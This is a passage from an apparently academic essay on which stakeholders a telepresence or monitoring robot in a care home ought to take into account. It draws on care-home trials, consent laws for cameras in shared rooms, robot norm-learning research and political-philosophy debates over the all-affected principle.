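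Finally, people have an interest in controlling recordings of themselves. A caller will soon forget a glimpse of someone, but can replay a recording, send it to a cousin, or use it as evidence in a complaint about the home. Nissenbaum now thinks her theory may need a sixth parameter for what the recipient does with the information. Under the current five, a relative who watches a recording once and one who posts it online may have received the same flow of information.

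A measure that protects one of these interests may not protect the others. Blurring a man's face makes him harder to recognise, but it does not make the call quieter or the robot's wheels safer.

The people around the caller have some of the same interests. In Niemelä and colleagues' trial, the family carried the laptop from room to room so that the resident could see her daughter's home. If the robot had been in a lounge, a dozen strangers would have seen a friend drinking coffee in the daughter's kitchen. The information then flows the other way, with the friend as its subject and the residents and staff as its recipients. If a child is in the kitchen, a parent may have to give consent. People at the caller's end can also be recipients, such as a husband who sits beside the caller and hears the whole lounge. The robot has no information about these people unless they come into view or make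 a noise, or the caller mentions them.

### Evidence from care homes

Niemelä and colleagues placed their robot in the room of an 83-year-old woman for 12 weeks. Her two daughters completed 29 calls, most lasting five to ten minutes. The researchers also interviewed three nurses, whose most common worry was privacy. The nurses were concerned for the woman, but also for visitors, other residents who came to her room, and staff, who would have to check whether a call was in progress before they talked about work. *Please Call Me?*, a paper on the same trial, also looked for calling practices that would protect staff and visitors as well as residents.

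The nurses also feared that relatives would want to watch or take part in care, even against the resident's wishes. They didn't know whether they could end a call on behalf of a resident who was unable to object, or whether the family would then suspect them of hiding something.

The group then ran two six-week trials in a public facility. Care workers disagreed about intimate care. Some would let a relative join by robot while they washed a bedridden resident, if the resident had agreed, and others would refuse. Sixteen staff members filled in a questionnaire. They were most willing to let a relative enter the resident's own room in an emergency, and they rejected visits to other residents' rooms. They found it more acceptable for relatives to join social gatherings than shared meals or health checks. Only five of the sixteen had used the robot themselves, and the sample is too small for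 statistical analysis.

The three residents who received the calls did not seem to mind that relatives could connect at any time, and one said that the family had no secrets from each other. We can infer little from this about the neighbours, who are not family. The researchers interviewed the receivers, their relatives and staff, but not the other residents. They kept the robots in the receivers' rooms, apart from some supervised drives in shared areas, and saw no caller record or spy on anyone else. The fears about the lounge are therefore mostly predictions by staff, who may also have been thinking of their own interest in not being watched.

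That interest also came up in a larger study. Jenkins and Draper held 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands for *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (2015). The 123 participants were older people aged 62 to 95, professional carers, and relatives or friends who provided care. They discussed fictional cases about a robot in an older person's home. One professional carer compared the robot to Big Brother and feared that someone could program it to turn against the carer. In a case about an older man who gambled online, some older participants said that his children's interests counted because they would have to deal with the debts. Jenkins and Draper conclude that a robot's designers should give carers' interests some weight, and that these interests should sometimes prevail.

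The participants distinguished between having an interest and having authority. Many thought the man's sons should make decisions about him, even though his daughters-in-law did as much of the caring. This matches the difference between a bystander and a principal. The study is limited because the cases were hypothetical, most participants came from the robot project's existing panels, and carers are much closer to the older person than a stranger at the next table would be.

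More recent work still concentrates on the people the robot serves. The loneliness and burden scores in the 2025 Canadian study do not measure the calls' effect on people nearby, and the bystander who benefited from a call in the 2026 study was a member of staff, not another resident. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications from a search in early 2023 and identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects. They sorted the benefits and hazards by three groups: care recipients, care providers (including relatives who provide care), and society with its health system. This scheme has no separate category for another resident in the lounge, who is a care recipient but is not served by this robot.

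Researchers who enter care homes do follow a norm about onlookers. When Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, shadowed caregivers in an American senior living facility, they asked each resident's permission before observing care in a private room, and the observer waited outside if the resident refused. To protect residents' privacy, they took only written notes. They evidently did not think the caregiver's permission or presence was enough without the resident's consent.

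### How the law treats bystanders

Some American states require a roommate's consent to a camera in a shared nursing-home bedroom, even though roommates already see each other day and night. The requirement makes sense only if someone who is already visible to others can still object to a camera.

In Minnesota, a resident who wants a camera in a shared room must sign a consent form, and the roommate or the roommate's representative must sign too, according to the Minnesota Office of Ombudsman for Long-Term Care's *Know Your Rights*. If the roommate refuses, the facility must try to accommodate the resident who wants the camera. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 144.6502* (2025), it can do so by offering that resident a place in another available shared room, so the roommate can stay.

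Staff have weaker protection. Residents normally have to notify them, but the Minnesota Department of Health's *Electronic Monitoring* says that a resident can use a device for 14 days without notifying the facility if, for example, they fear retaliation. This exception makes sense for a law partly meant to reveal mistreatment, and it shows that two bystanders in the same room can have claims of different strength.

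Illinois passed its electronic monitoring law after several other states, including Texas (Hinshaw, *Electronic Monitoring in Long-Term Care Facilities to be Allowed*, 2015). The state's consent form has a place for the roommate's signature (Hinshaw, *Electronic Monitoring Notification and Consent Form Released*, 2016). An amendment signed in June 2026 will extend the law from nursing homes to assisted living and shared housing on 1 January 2027 (Hinshaw, *Right to Electronic Monitoring Extended to Illinois Assisted and Shared Living Facilities*, 2026).

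These laws do not neatly fit a telepresence robot. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0494* covers devices with a "fixed position" video camera that a resident uses in his or her own room, which hardly describes a robot on wheels. Vista Prairie Management's *Electronic Monitoring policy* reproduces Minnesota's wider definition, which includes a device that "captures, records, or broadcasts", so a live call might qualify without any recording. But Minnesota's law also concerns residents' rooms and private living units. If a roommate's veto were extended to the lounge, any one of a dozen people could block every call.

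European courts have considered home cameras that record people outside the home. Data-protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, but in *Ryneš* the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this exemption did not cover a man's home security camera that also filmed a public space and stored the footage, even though he used it to protect his family and property, as the law firm Kingsley Napley (2015) reports. The General Data Protection Regulation has since replaced the directive in that case, and it keeps the household exemption.

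*Ryneš* therefore gives passers-by legal protection even though anyone on the street could see them. It does not settle the case of an unrecorded live call, and a lounge is not quite a public space. A care home that runs a robot as part of its service would struggle to claim that this was a household activity. The ruling does not let a passer-by forbid the camera, because the law still takes into account the owner's legitimate interest in protecting life, health and property.

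## How does the set of stakeholders change with context?

Two of the Dublin researchers later developed the lounge example into a group of test cases. *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2022) describes seven scenarios in which a care robot faces conflicting values, based on published research and informal conversations with care workers, elderly patients and family members. The scenarios have no official answers. A care home can judge whether a robot's behaviour in each one fits the home's principles.

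In three of the scenarios, a remote caller drives a telepresence robot, so the robot has to decide whether to let the caller in, not whether to place a call. The call could be the same in all three, such as a ten-minute chat between a daughter and her mother, so that only one feature changes at a time. The starting case is the mother alone in her own bedroom, where she and her daughter are the only stakeholders.

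### Changing one thing at a time

If the mother is in the common area instead, the other patients also become stakeholders. Ramanayake and Nallur describe a conflict between the caller's autonomy, meaning her freedom to go where she likes with the camera on, and the privacy of the people in the room. Those people include the mother, who may not want an outsider to see her with the other patients.

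The lounge adds stakeholders only because there are people in it. A call there late in the evening, when it is empty, affects the same two people as a call in the bedroom. But a place can also matter because of who it belongs to. In another scenario, the receiver is happy to take calls anywhere, but she is visiting a bedridden patient who does not want anyone to see or hear her. Ramanayake and Nallur think that people should have complete privacy in their own rooms, so the patient has the strongest privacy claim of the three. Even if the patient were in hospital and the receiver had come to water her plants, the patient could be a stakeholder, because the camera could show her medicines and family photographs.

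If the receiver is in her own bedroom and a friend is visiting, there are again three stakeholders, but this time the room belongs to the receiver, so her wish to take the call carries more weight. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot could reasonably let the caller in. The friend, unlike the bedridden patient, can also step outside.

What people are doing also matters. Ramanayake and Nallur think it might be wrong for the robot to enter while a visiting care worker is treating the receiver, bathing her or changing her clothes. The same three people are involved as when the care worker drops in for a chat, but the care worker and the receiver now have much stronger reasons to object. A change of activity can also add a stakeholder. If the care worker starts telling a colleague about another resident's illness, that resident becomes a stakeholder in the call despite being elsewhere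 in the building.

The caller's role mostly affects how much the call matters. According to Ramanayake and Nallur, a home that uses the robot for remote care might give priority to the autonomy of a doctor or care worker who is calling, while one that uses it for family calls might put the residents' privacy first. But a doctor's call is important mainly for the receiver's health, so "autonomy" is an odd name for what is at stake. A robot that based the priority on the doctor's freedom of movement would give the same priority to a doctor who called for a chat. The role can also change who else is with the caller, since a daughter may have children in her kitchen while a doctor is probably alone in an office.

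Prior consent could also change what the robot should do in the common area. A person who has consented may still be a stakeholder, since the call might upset them, and their consent may come with conditions. Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* lets residents and their roommates set conditions when they agree to a camera in their room. They can rule out sound or live broadcasting, for example, or require someone to turn the camera off during medical examinations, while somebody is dressing, or when a lawyer or intimate partner visits. They can also withdraw their consent at any time. Visitors have no such say, and the home only has to warn them with a sign at the entrance. A robot that followed rules like these would need to know what is happening in the room before it could tell whether a resident's consent applied.

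Finally, the set can change during a call. Under the Minnesota law, a resident must remove or disable the camera before a new roommate moves in, unless the newcomer has already agreed in writing. Roommates change less often than the people in a lounge, where somebody new may arrive every few minutes. A robot that lists the stakeholders only when the call begins will miss a woman who sits down beside the receiver three minutes later. One solution is to treat continuing the call as a new action at each moment $t$, with its own stakeholder set $S(\text{continue}, c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context at $t$. The robot then has to check again whenever someone enters, leaves or starts doing something different. A person who walks out no longer has a stake in whether the call continues, but still has a stake in what happens to any recording the caller has made.

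### Who is in the set, and how much they count

Some of these changes add people to the set of stakeholders or remove them, as when the other patients come into view. Others change only how much weight a stakeholder's interests should have, as when the care worker stops chatting and begins a treatment.

In another of Ramanayake and Nallur's scenarios, context changes both the set of stakeholders and their weights. A monitoring robot follows a patient and records video to detect signs of trouble. The patient visits a bedridden patient in her room. Once the robot considers following, the bedridden patient joins the set, and her privacy conflicts with the monitored patient's well-being. After that, the set stays the same but the weights shift. The longer the robot waits outside, the more reason there is for concern about the monitored patient, especially if that patient is in poor physical health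 or has declining mental abilities. A possible compromise is for the robot to wait as long as such a visit usually lasts and then go in.

The same two researchers tested the effect of waiting in a computer simulation, which they describe in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. It had only one stakeholder, a resident who goes into the bathroom and tells a monitoring robot not to follow. A typical visit lasts ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five. They compared three versions of the robot:

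- The rule-following robot always obeys the instruction.
- The utilitarian robot adds up scores for the resident's autonomy, the resident's well-being and the robot's own battery level.
- The rule-bending robot also calculates scores, but can set a rule aside when a store of expert judgements about similar cases supports doing so.

The rule-following, utilitarian and rule-bending robots all stayed outside during an ordinary ten-minute visit. When the resident never came out, the rule-bending robot went in at step 43 of the simulation, where each step represents 30 seconds. The utilitarian robot went in at step 271, almost two hours later, and the rule-following robot never did. When the resident had a history of three emergencies, the rule-bending robot went in at step 23, although the visit lasted only the usual ten minutes. It also went in at step 43 when the resident was merely slow, which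 violated the resident's autonomy for no benefit. There was only one stakeholder throughout, so the robot's decisions changed only because of the weights.

The table sorts the scenarios by these two effects. The first row is the original bedroom example, and the others come from Ramanayake and Nallur.

| Context | Stakeholder set | Values in conflict | What can change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
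| Video call, receiver alone in her bedroom | Caller, receiver | None given | None given |
| Video call, common area | Caller, receiver, other patients | Privacy and autonomy | Purpose of the robot, prior consent |
| Video call, bedridden patient's room | Caller, receiver, bedridden patient | Privacy and autonomy | Whether the caller is a relative, doctor or care worker |
| Video call, receiver's bedroom with a visitor | Caller, receiver, visitor | Privacy and autonomy | Whether the visitor is a friend or is giving treatment |
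| Monitoring robot, bedridden patient's room | Monitored patient, bedridden patient | Privacy and well-being | Waiting time, the monitored patient's health |
| Monitoring robot, patient asleep in their room | Monitored patient | Privacy and well-being | Sleep apnoea or a history of heart trouble |
| Monitoring robot, patient in the bathroom | Monitored patient | Autonomy and well-being | Time inside, history of falls, memory |
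| Assistive robot, patient ignores a medication reminder | Patient | Autonomy and well-being | Danger of missing the dose, ability to decide |

A fixed list of stakeholders for each robot cannot identify the stakeholders in a particular call, because the telepresence robot has a different set in each of its four rows. A fixed list for each room fails too, since the bedridden patient's room appears twice with different sets. Even a list for each combination of robot and room would sometimes be wrong in the receiver's bedroom, where a visitor may or may not be present. A fixed list for each robot is still a sensible way to decide whom to interview about it. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* used such a list to recruit 23 participants, two of whom were bystanders.

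The two effects also need different corrections. Suppose a call in the lounge benefits the caller and receiver by a combined 2 units and harms a man across the table by 0.5. If the home decides that privacy should count five times as much, his loss rises to 2.5 and the robot refuses the call. But if the robot has not noticed him, it counts his loss as zero, which is still zero when multiplied by five, and it allows the call. A home that sees its robot ignoring people's privacy could therefore keep raising the weight without fixing the problem.

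The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a person joins the set when the effect on them passes a threshold. Turning up the volume can take a woman in the far corner from hearing nothing to hearing everything. Other people's behaviour can also push the effect past the threshold. One quiet call may not bother anyone in the lounge, but six at once might bother everybody. Ramanayake and colleagues discuss other actions that become harmful only when enough people do them, such as picking flowers in a public garden. They note that recognising such cases during operation is still computationally difficult for a machine.

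### How the robot's options change the set

"Calling the receiver" can mean several different actions, and each affects different people. If the receiver is in the lounge, the robot might have the following options:

| Option | People affected, besides the caller and receiver |
|---|---|
| Full video call | Everyone in view or within earshot |
| Audio only | Everyone within earshot, including people behind the robot |
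| Video with other people's faces blurred | Everyone within earshot, and anyone the caller can still recognise |
| Waiting outside until the receiver comes out | Anyone whose way the robot blocks |
| Asking a care worker to fetch the receiver | The care worker, and residents who need her at that moment |

Every option affects someone. Switching to audio only protects a man sitting silently in view, but not two friends talking behind the robot. Waiting outside protects all three, but the caller has to wait and may miss her mother altogether.

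Ramanayake and Nallur recognise that robots with different abilities may resolve the same scenario differently, but their list of stakeholders does not fully reflect this. For the monitoring robot outside the bedridden patient's room, they list only the two patients. They then suggest that the robot could alert a care worker, which might improve both privacy and well-being, but they warn that an unnecessary alert could take her away from a patient who needs her more. That patient and the care worker are both stakeholders in the alert. This problem did not arise in the bathroom simulation, where the robot could only stay outside, go in or go to its charging station.

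To compare its options fairly, a robot therefore needs to consider everyone whom at least one of them affects. In symbols, if the options are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the relevant group is the union of their stakeholder sets:

$$S(a_1,c) \cup S(a_2,c) \cup \dots \cup S(a_n,c)$$

If the robot counted only the people in the lounge as stakeholders, it would assume that calling the care worker has no downside for people elsewhere.

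### Robots that switch norms with the context

Some researchers have tried to make robots sensitive to context by having them recognise what kind of situation they are in and activate the norms that belong to it, rather than list the people affected. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. They give each norm a strength between −1 for the firmest prohibition and +1 for the firmest requirement. A hospital robot that enters a patient's room would activate one group of norms if the patient is alone and a slightly different group if a doctor or visitor is present. This is similar to the difference between the receiver's bedroom with and without a friend in it.

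To find out how closely people tie norms to contexts, researchers showed 80 participants pictures of eight scenes, including a library, a beach and a cave. Participants had a minute per scene to list what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers kept the ten most common requirements and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene, which gave 80 of each. Seventy of the requirements appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the prohibitions. In another experiment, 100 participants judged whether norms applied to a scene. They accepted more than 90 per cent of the requirements that belonged to the scene and about half of those taken from other scenes. The difference was much smaller for prohibitions, which people also took longer to recognise.

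These results support the idea of storing norms by context, although a library and a cave have much less in common than a lounge and a dining room. They also suggest that care robots may not be taught some of the norms that protect bystanders. These norms are often prohibitions, such as not filming people without asking, and Malle and colleagues expect people to be more likely to teach a robot requirements than prohibitions. Staff who explain how to behave in the lounge may therefore leave them out. The researchers propose a game in which the robot suggests actions and people correct it when it mistakes the context, overlooks a norm or gives one the wrong strength. As of 2020, they had not yet tested the full model.

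Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, describes a working combination of place recognition and planning. A wheeled robot uses laser scans to tell whether it is in a corridor, a laboratory, a study room or a washroom. It passes the result to a planner, which has to find a series of steps that reaches a goal without breaking any norm. If a norm forbids $x$ in context $C$, the planner accepts only plans that satisfy

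$$\forall k,\; \neg\,(C_k \wedge x_k)$$

This means that the robot may not be in context $C$ while $x is true$ at any step $k$. In the test, Jackson and collaborators commanded the robot to report who was in each place. To do so, it had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture, and then report. One norm forbade pictures in the washroom. The planner produced the three steps everywhere else, but in the washroom it found no acceptable plan and identified the conflict between taking a picture and being there. Because the robot checks the whole plan in advance, it can refuse before it makes any noise.

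The test was small. The team used recorded laser data and did not have the robot carry out the plans, and people had written the norm beforehand. The robot also recognises only places, so it would not photograph an empty washroom but would photograph a student crying in the study room. But the rule protects everyone in the washroom even if the robot fails to detect them, which is an advantage over a list of stakeholders. That advantage disappears if the robot is allowed to break the rule, because it then has to identify whom the rule was protecting.

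Norms written in advance also become outdated when residents change their minds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a software agent on Microsoft Teams that learns privacy norms from its users. For example, one user tells it that it must share her likes about AI. SocialBot turns the sentence into a norm and takes it into account when someone asks for that information. A telepresence robot with this ability could let a resident withdraw consent mid-call by saying so, although a resident who is asleep would still depend on the norms that others had given the robot.

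Homes also differ in their rules, so a robot must not rely on what is usual elsewhere. *LUDIUS* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, checks for this mistake by reversing the house rule in 11 episodes that depend on one. When a model has passed an episode under the original rule, the test checks whether it also passes under the reversed rule. A model that passed only by following custom would then fail.

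*NormAct* (2026) tests robots on unstated norms, such as keeping out of private rooms and not interrupting people. The robot receives an ordinary goal and a view of the scene, with either no hint, a hint about the general kind of norm, or the exact rule. A robot that behaves well only when given the exact rule can obey the norm but has not recognised that it applies. In a care home, such a robot would stay out of the bedridden patient's room only if someone told it to.

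## How far should the set of affected people extend?

A robot that has identified its options and the home's rules must still decide where to stop looking for affected people. Suppose a daughter has a ten-minute video call with her mother in the lounge. Several residents are on camera, and a man sitting behind the robot, out of view, hears every word. The robot has asked a care worker to help the mother with her hearing aid, so a resident upstairs waits longer for help getting to the toilet. The daughter mentions that her brother has lost his job, and a room full of strangers hears it. The call goes well, which makes the manager slightly more likely to allow calls in the lounge as a rule, and that rule would also affect people who have not yet moved in.

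The table gives invented values for these effects, in the same units as the earlier example, where the caller and the receiver each gained 1 from a call in the lounge.

| Person | Loss if it happens | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident on camera | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Man who only hears the call | 0.3 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Resident upstairs, waiting for the care worker | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
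| Brother, whom the daughter talks about | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Each later resident, if this call tips the policy | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the formal test includes the first three. The resident upstairs stands to lose more than the man within earshot, so expected losses do not shrink steadily with distance, and a robot that considered only the people in the lounge would leave her out. *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), which deals with voting rights, treats physical distance as a stand-in for how often, widely, deeply and certainly people interact. Distance was once a fairly good stand-in, but a grown-up child abroad can now matter more to someone than the people next door, as in the families telepresence robots are meant to serve.

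The brother falls below the threshold, but he may still have a claim, for example if he spoke to his family in confidence. His sister would be the one breaking that confidence, although the robot gives her a larger audience by choosing the lounge. The robot can hardly know that she will mention him, but since families discuss private matters, it can offer them a quieter place to talk.

The later residents are a harder case because each is below the threshold, yet if there are 40 of them, their expected losses add up to 2, as much as the caller and receiver gain together. Lowering the threshold would include them, but also many people about whom the robot can only guess. It makes more sense to treat the policy as a separate action that the manager decides on. The loss of 50 is then no longer a one-in-a-thousand side effect of a single call, so every later resident who faces it is clearly a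 stakeholder. The manager also has to weigh that loss against the calls many of these residents would gain.

### The all-affected principle

Political philosophers face a similar problem in deciding who should get to vote. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to how much it relevantly affects them. One of his examples is Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament, while the Danes had hardly any say, even though they would probably have suffered most of the harm from a serious accident.

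Supporters hope the principle will solve the boundary problem, the question of who should take part in a democratic decision. A group cannot settle this by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote. Suppose a care home holds a ballot on whether to allow calls in the lounge. A ban would mainly affect distant relatives and the residents they call, while permission would mainly affect the people who sit in the lounge. Who is affected therefore seems to depend on the outcome of the ballot, which itself depends on who votes.

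In a 1983 paper that Arrhenius quotes, the political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that an infinite regress defeats the principle. Before the affected people can vote on an issue, someone has to decide who they are, and that decision should presumably also belong to the people it affects, and so on. Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to settle the matter by a vote. Who is affected depends on a decision's consequences and on which ones matter, and a majority can be wrong about both. This answers the logical objection, but people will still disagree about which consequences matter. Arrhenius accepts that one might want a vote on that question, ideally among everyone.

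Arrhenius also answers a charge of circularity from the political theorist David Miller. If one policy harms a group and the other leaves it alone, we seem to need to know the outcome before we can decide whether to include the group. Arrhenius replies that the group has a stake in the choice whichever policy wins, because the two outcomes differ for it. Similarly, a man who would lose 0.5 from a lounge call and nothing from a bedroom call is a stakeholder in the robot's choice, even if the call takes place in the bedroom.

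### Why possible effects include nearly everyone

Robert Goodin, another political philosopher, takes the principle much further. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) would give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) sets out the reasoning, which comes from an earlier article by Goodin. Suppose one option would change only A's situation and the other would change only B's. If only the person whose situation actually changes may vote, nobody knows who that is until the vote is over, so both should take part. But any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so nearly everyone has something at stake in nearly every decision. Goodin accepts that, in an ideal world, practically everyone would vote on practically everything.

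An hour of a robot's time also has countless other uses. Arrhenius thinks we can avoid the conclusion by counting only people with something at stake between the available options, or by scaling people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake. For a robot choosing between the lounge and the bedroom, this keeps the set small. However, both methods start from a fixed list of options, and Goodin's argument is partly about who should influence that list. If the designer never gave the robot the option of reading aloud to residents without families, the robot's choices can't affect whether it reads to them, so this gives them no stake in those choices. Their complaint is about the design, so the designer has to consider more people than the robot does.

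Goodin also argues that including too many voters does no harm, because people with no interest in an issue would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a million unaffected people voting on a matter that concerns only a thousand. In reality, these voters would bring trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices, and the thousand would lose control of their own affairs.

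The robot can still face this problem because it works with estimates. A person whom the call does not affect should add exactly zero to the total, but if the robot wrongly predicts a loss of 0.01 for each of 200 such people, the errors add up to 2 and cancel the whole benefit of the call. A threshold of 0.1 per person removes all these errors, which is a better reason for having a threshold than reducing computation.

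The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone a law binds. Olympe de Gouges, an early feminist, appealed to this idea during the French Revolution when she argued that women who could go to the scaffold should also be able to enter the legislature. Arrhenius doubts that the all-subjected principle includes fewer people, though it seems to. South Africa could prosecute any visitor who broke its laws there, so in one natural sense its laws already bind people all over the world.

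The all-subjected principle has the opposite fault when applied to a single call. It leaves out the man on camera because he isn't being ordered to do anything. The principle works better for the home's rules. A rule that residents must either accept being on screen or leave the lounge binds all of them, including those who are in bed today.

### From a vote to consideration

A robot does not owe everyone in the lounge a vote on what it does. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) distinguishes who should make a decision from how they should make it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, but none gets a vote on whom she marries. She should still be sensitive to the feelings of those she rejects. The robot could likewise have a duty to consider the man at the table without giving him a veto.

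Several points from the democratic debate also apply to this weaker duty. Being affected is a reason to be considered, who is affected depends on the available options, and a remote possibility deserves less weight than a near certainty.

Whelan's regress does not apply to the robot, because it can consider people without anyone first voting on who they are. Whelan also worried that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. That would be unworkable for a government, but the robot has to make a new list of affected people for every call anyway.

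A person can count as affected without being able to take part in the decision. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents can have a vote, and that some beings with interests are not agents. A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to join in a decision, but the robot can still take her interests into account. The same article proposes limiting the harm that a group may do to outsiders instead of giving them votes. Care homes can limit harm in a similar way, for example by banning recording in the lounge.

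Even a duty to consider everyone affected would be too broad. *Who Should Decide?* gives the example of a university hiring a lecturer. The decision probably affects the candidates most, but the committee should not weigh how badly each of them needs the job, because that would defeat the purpose of hiring. Similarly, a care home resident without a family may feel lonelier after overhearing the call. The robot could offer her some company afterwards, but refusing the call on her account would defeat the purpose of having a robot that connects families.

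Other effects come from what philosophers call nosy preferences. Arrhenius argues that if your choice of books disgusts me, I should have no power over what you read, even if my well-being is seriously at stake. If a man in the lounge is upset because the daughter on the screen has married a woman, the robot could turn the volume down for him, but it should not end the call because he disapproves.

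### Three ways to draw a line

Suppose a quiet resident dislikes being on camera. She has never complained, has no relatives who would complain for her, and a call harms her by only 0.2. The home has told residents that it will ask before showing them on video, so she also has a small but real claim.

One way to draw the line is by the size and probability of the effect. Her loss of 0.2 is certain, so her expected loss is also 0.2, above a threshold of 0.1. Her lack of power makes no difference. If she lost only 0.05 per call, she would fail the welfare condition every time, even though 300 calls a year would add up to a loss of 15. She would remain in the set because of her claim, and a review of the whole policy would count the accumulated loss. The practical weakness is that the robot has to detect her dislike, which is hard if she never complains.

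Another way comes from management research. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, classify a firm's stakeholders by three attributes:

- Power is the ability to impose one's will on the firm.
- Legitimacy means that people generally regard the stakeholder's claim or relationship with the firm as proper.
- Urgency means that the claim is important to the stakeholder and that they would find a delay unacceptable.

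Salience is the priority managers give to a stakeholder's claims. Mitchell and colleagues predict that it will be low for stakeholders in whom managers see one of these attributes, moderate for two and high for three. The quiet resident has only legitimacy. Her claim is time-sensitive, because the call will soon be over, but it isn't important enough to her to be urgent. She is therefore a "discretionary" stakeholder, whom managers are under no pressure to deal with. If cameras terrified her, her claim would also be urgent, and she would be a "dependent" stakeholder, who needs a more powerful ally. Local residents and wildlife were in this position after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, and the state government and the courts acted on their behalf. A nurse could do the same for her. Without such an ally, she would probably get less attention than another resident's son who threatens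 to go to the newspapers over a groundless complaint.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it describes whom managers notice, not who deserves notice. This is a fair defense of the part about salience, since predicting that managers will neglect quiet people does not endorse the neglect. Mitchell and colleagues describe salience this way themselves, and *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (2021) still presents the task as explaining how managers identify and assess stakeholders. But the part of the theory that identifies stakeholders rests on an openly normative assumption that the three attributes mark out the people to whom managers should pay attention. One attribute is enough, so the quiet resident is a stakeholder by that standard. So is someone who has only power, although the formal test does not count power as a stake.

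Salience theory is useful as a warning that staff are likely to overlook people who have legitimate claims but no power. A designer would be wrong to use salience to decide how much each resident's interests count.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualist approach suggests asking to whom an action must be justifiable. Everson's *A Unified Moral Terrain?* quotes the central idea from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this test, too, the quiet resident's power and silence are irrelevant. She could reasonably reject a principle that lets a robot show her to strangers when it could just as easily face the wall. She could not reasonably reject one that allows some conversation in a lounge, because a ban would burden everyone who wants company there.

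On the usual reading, this test compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In the earlier example with one other resident in the lounge, a call there leaves him 0.5 worse off than a call in the bedroom. Moving to the bedroom leaves the receiver 0.4 worse off and the caller 0.2. His objection is the strongest, so the robot should move, even though the lounge has the higher total. If we put the quiet resident in his place, her objection of 0.2 is weaker than the receiver's 0.4, so, leaving her claim aside, the call can stay in the lounge.

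If thirty residents each lose 0.2, the combined loss is 6, but a strict one-at-a-time comparison still favours the lounge. Contractualists disagree about whether numbers can matter in such cases. "Reasonably" also leaves a lot to judgment, so the test suits people writing the home's rules better than a robot during a call. The robot can make its list from expected effects and known claims, and apply rules the home has already tested this way.

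The contractualist test becomes less certain if the quiet resident has advanced dementia. Scanlon's theory applies most directly to beings with "judgment-sensitive attitudes", roughly, attitudes they can form and revise for reasons. It allows a trustee to object on behalf of humans who lack them. Elmore, who criticises the theory's scope, doubts that this is the best account of what we owe such people. The other residents would still have to count her, but the theory would need an extra step to explain why.

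Animals and people not yet born raise the question of moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for its own sake. A utilitarian who cares about all suffering would include a resident's cat that the robot frightens. Scanlon thinks an animal's pain gives us a reason to prevent it, but he leaves animals outside the core of what we owe to each other. Elmore argues that we have duties to many companion animals. People not yet born cannot vote, though Goodin suggests guardians could represent their interests, as they do for children. These future people hardly matter for a single call, and most of the home's later residents are already alive. They matter more if the home keeps recordings for decades, since a video of a confused woman in the lounge could embarrass a great-grandchild not yet born.

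## How have designers and machines chosen whom to consider?

In existing systems, a person nearly always draws up the list of stakeholders. A design team may do this months before the robot arrives, or a researcher may write the list into a simulation. Some developers name only roles, such as "coworker", and the software responds to whoever fills them at the time.

### Lists made at design time

Value sensitive design is a method for building technology around the values of the people it affects. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2008) ask designers to identify both direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. In one of their case studies, which resembles the lounge, workers in offices without a view had a large display showing live video of a public plaza. The workers were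 direct stakeholders and the people crossing the plaza were indirect ones, so the researchers also asked people in the plaza what they thought of the camera.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005), in *Responsible Risk Analysis for Software Development*, make the search more systematic. To prepare their software development impact statement, a team pairs each task in a project with each stakeholder and checks whether the task could harm that stakeholder. For a telepresence robot, one pairing might be "choose the microphone" and "residents who are not on the call". Checking every pairing is slow, since a project with 20 tasks and eight groups has 160 of them, but it makes the team consider the other residents when it chooses the microphone as well as when it plans the robot's route. The method still depends on somebody having listed those residents as stakeholders.

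The European Union's AI Act will make a list of this kind compulsory for some organisations. Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must include the categories of people and groups that the system's use is likely to affect in the specific context, and the organisation must update it when it goes out of date. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the start of this duty to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). An ordinary telepresence robot is probably not on the Act's high-risk list, but one that recognised residents' faces or read their emotions might be. A care home whose robot used face recognition to identify who is in the lounge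 might therefore have to write the assessment.

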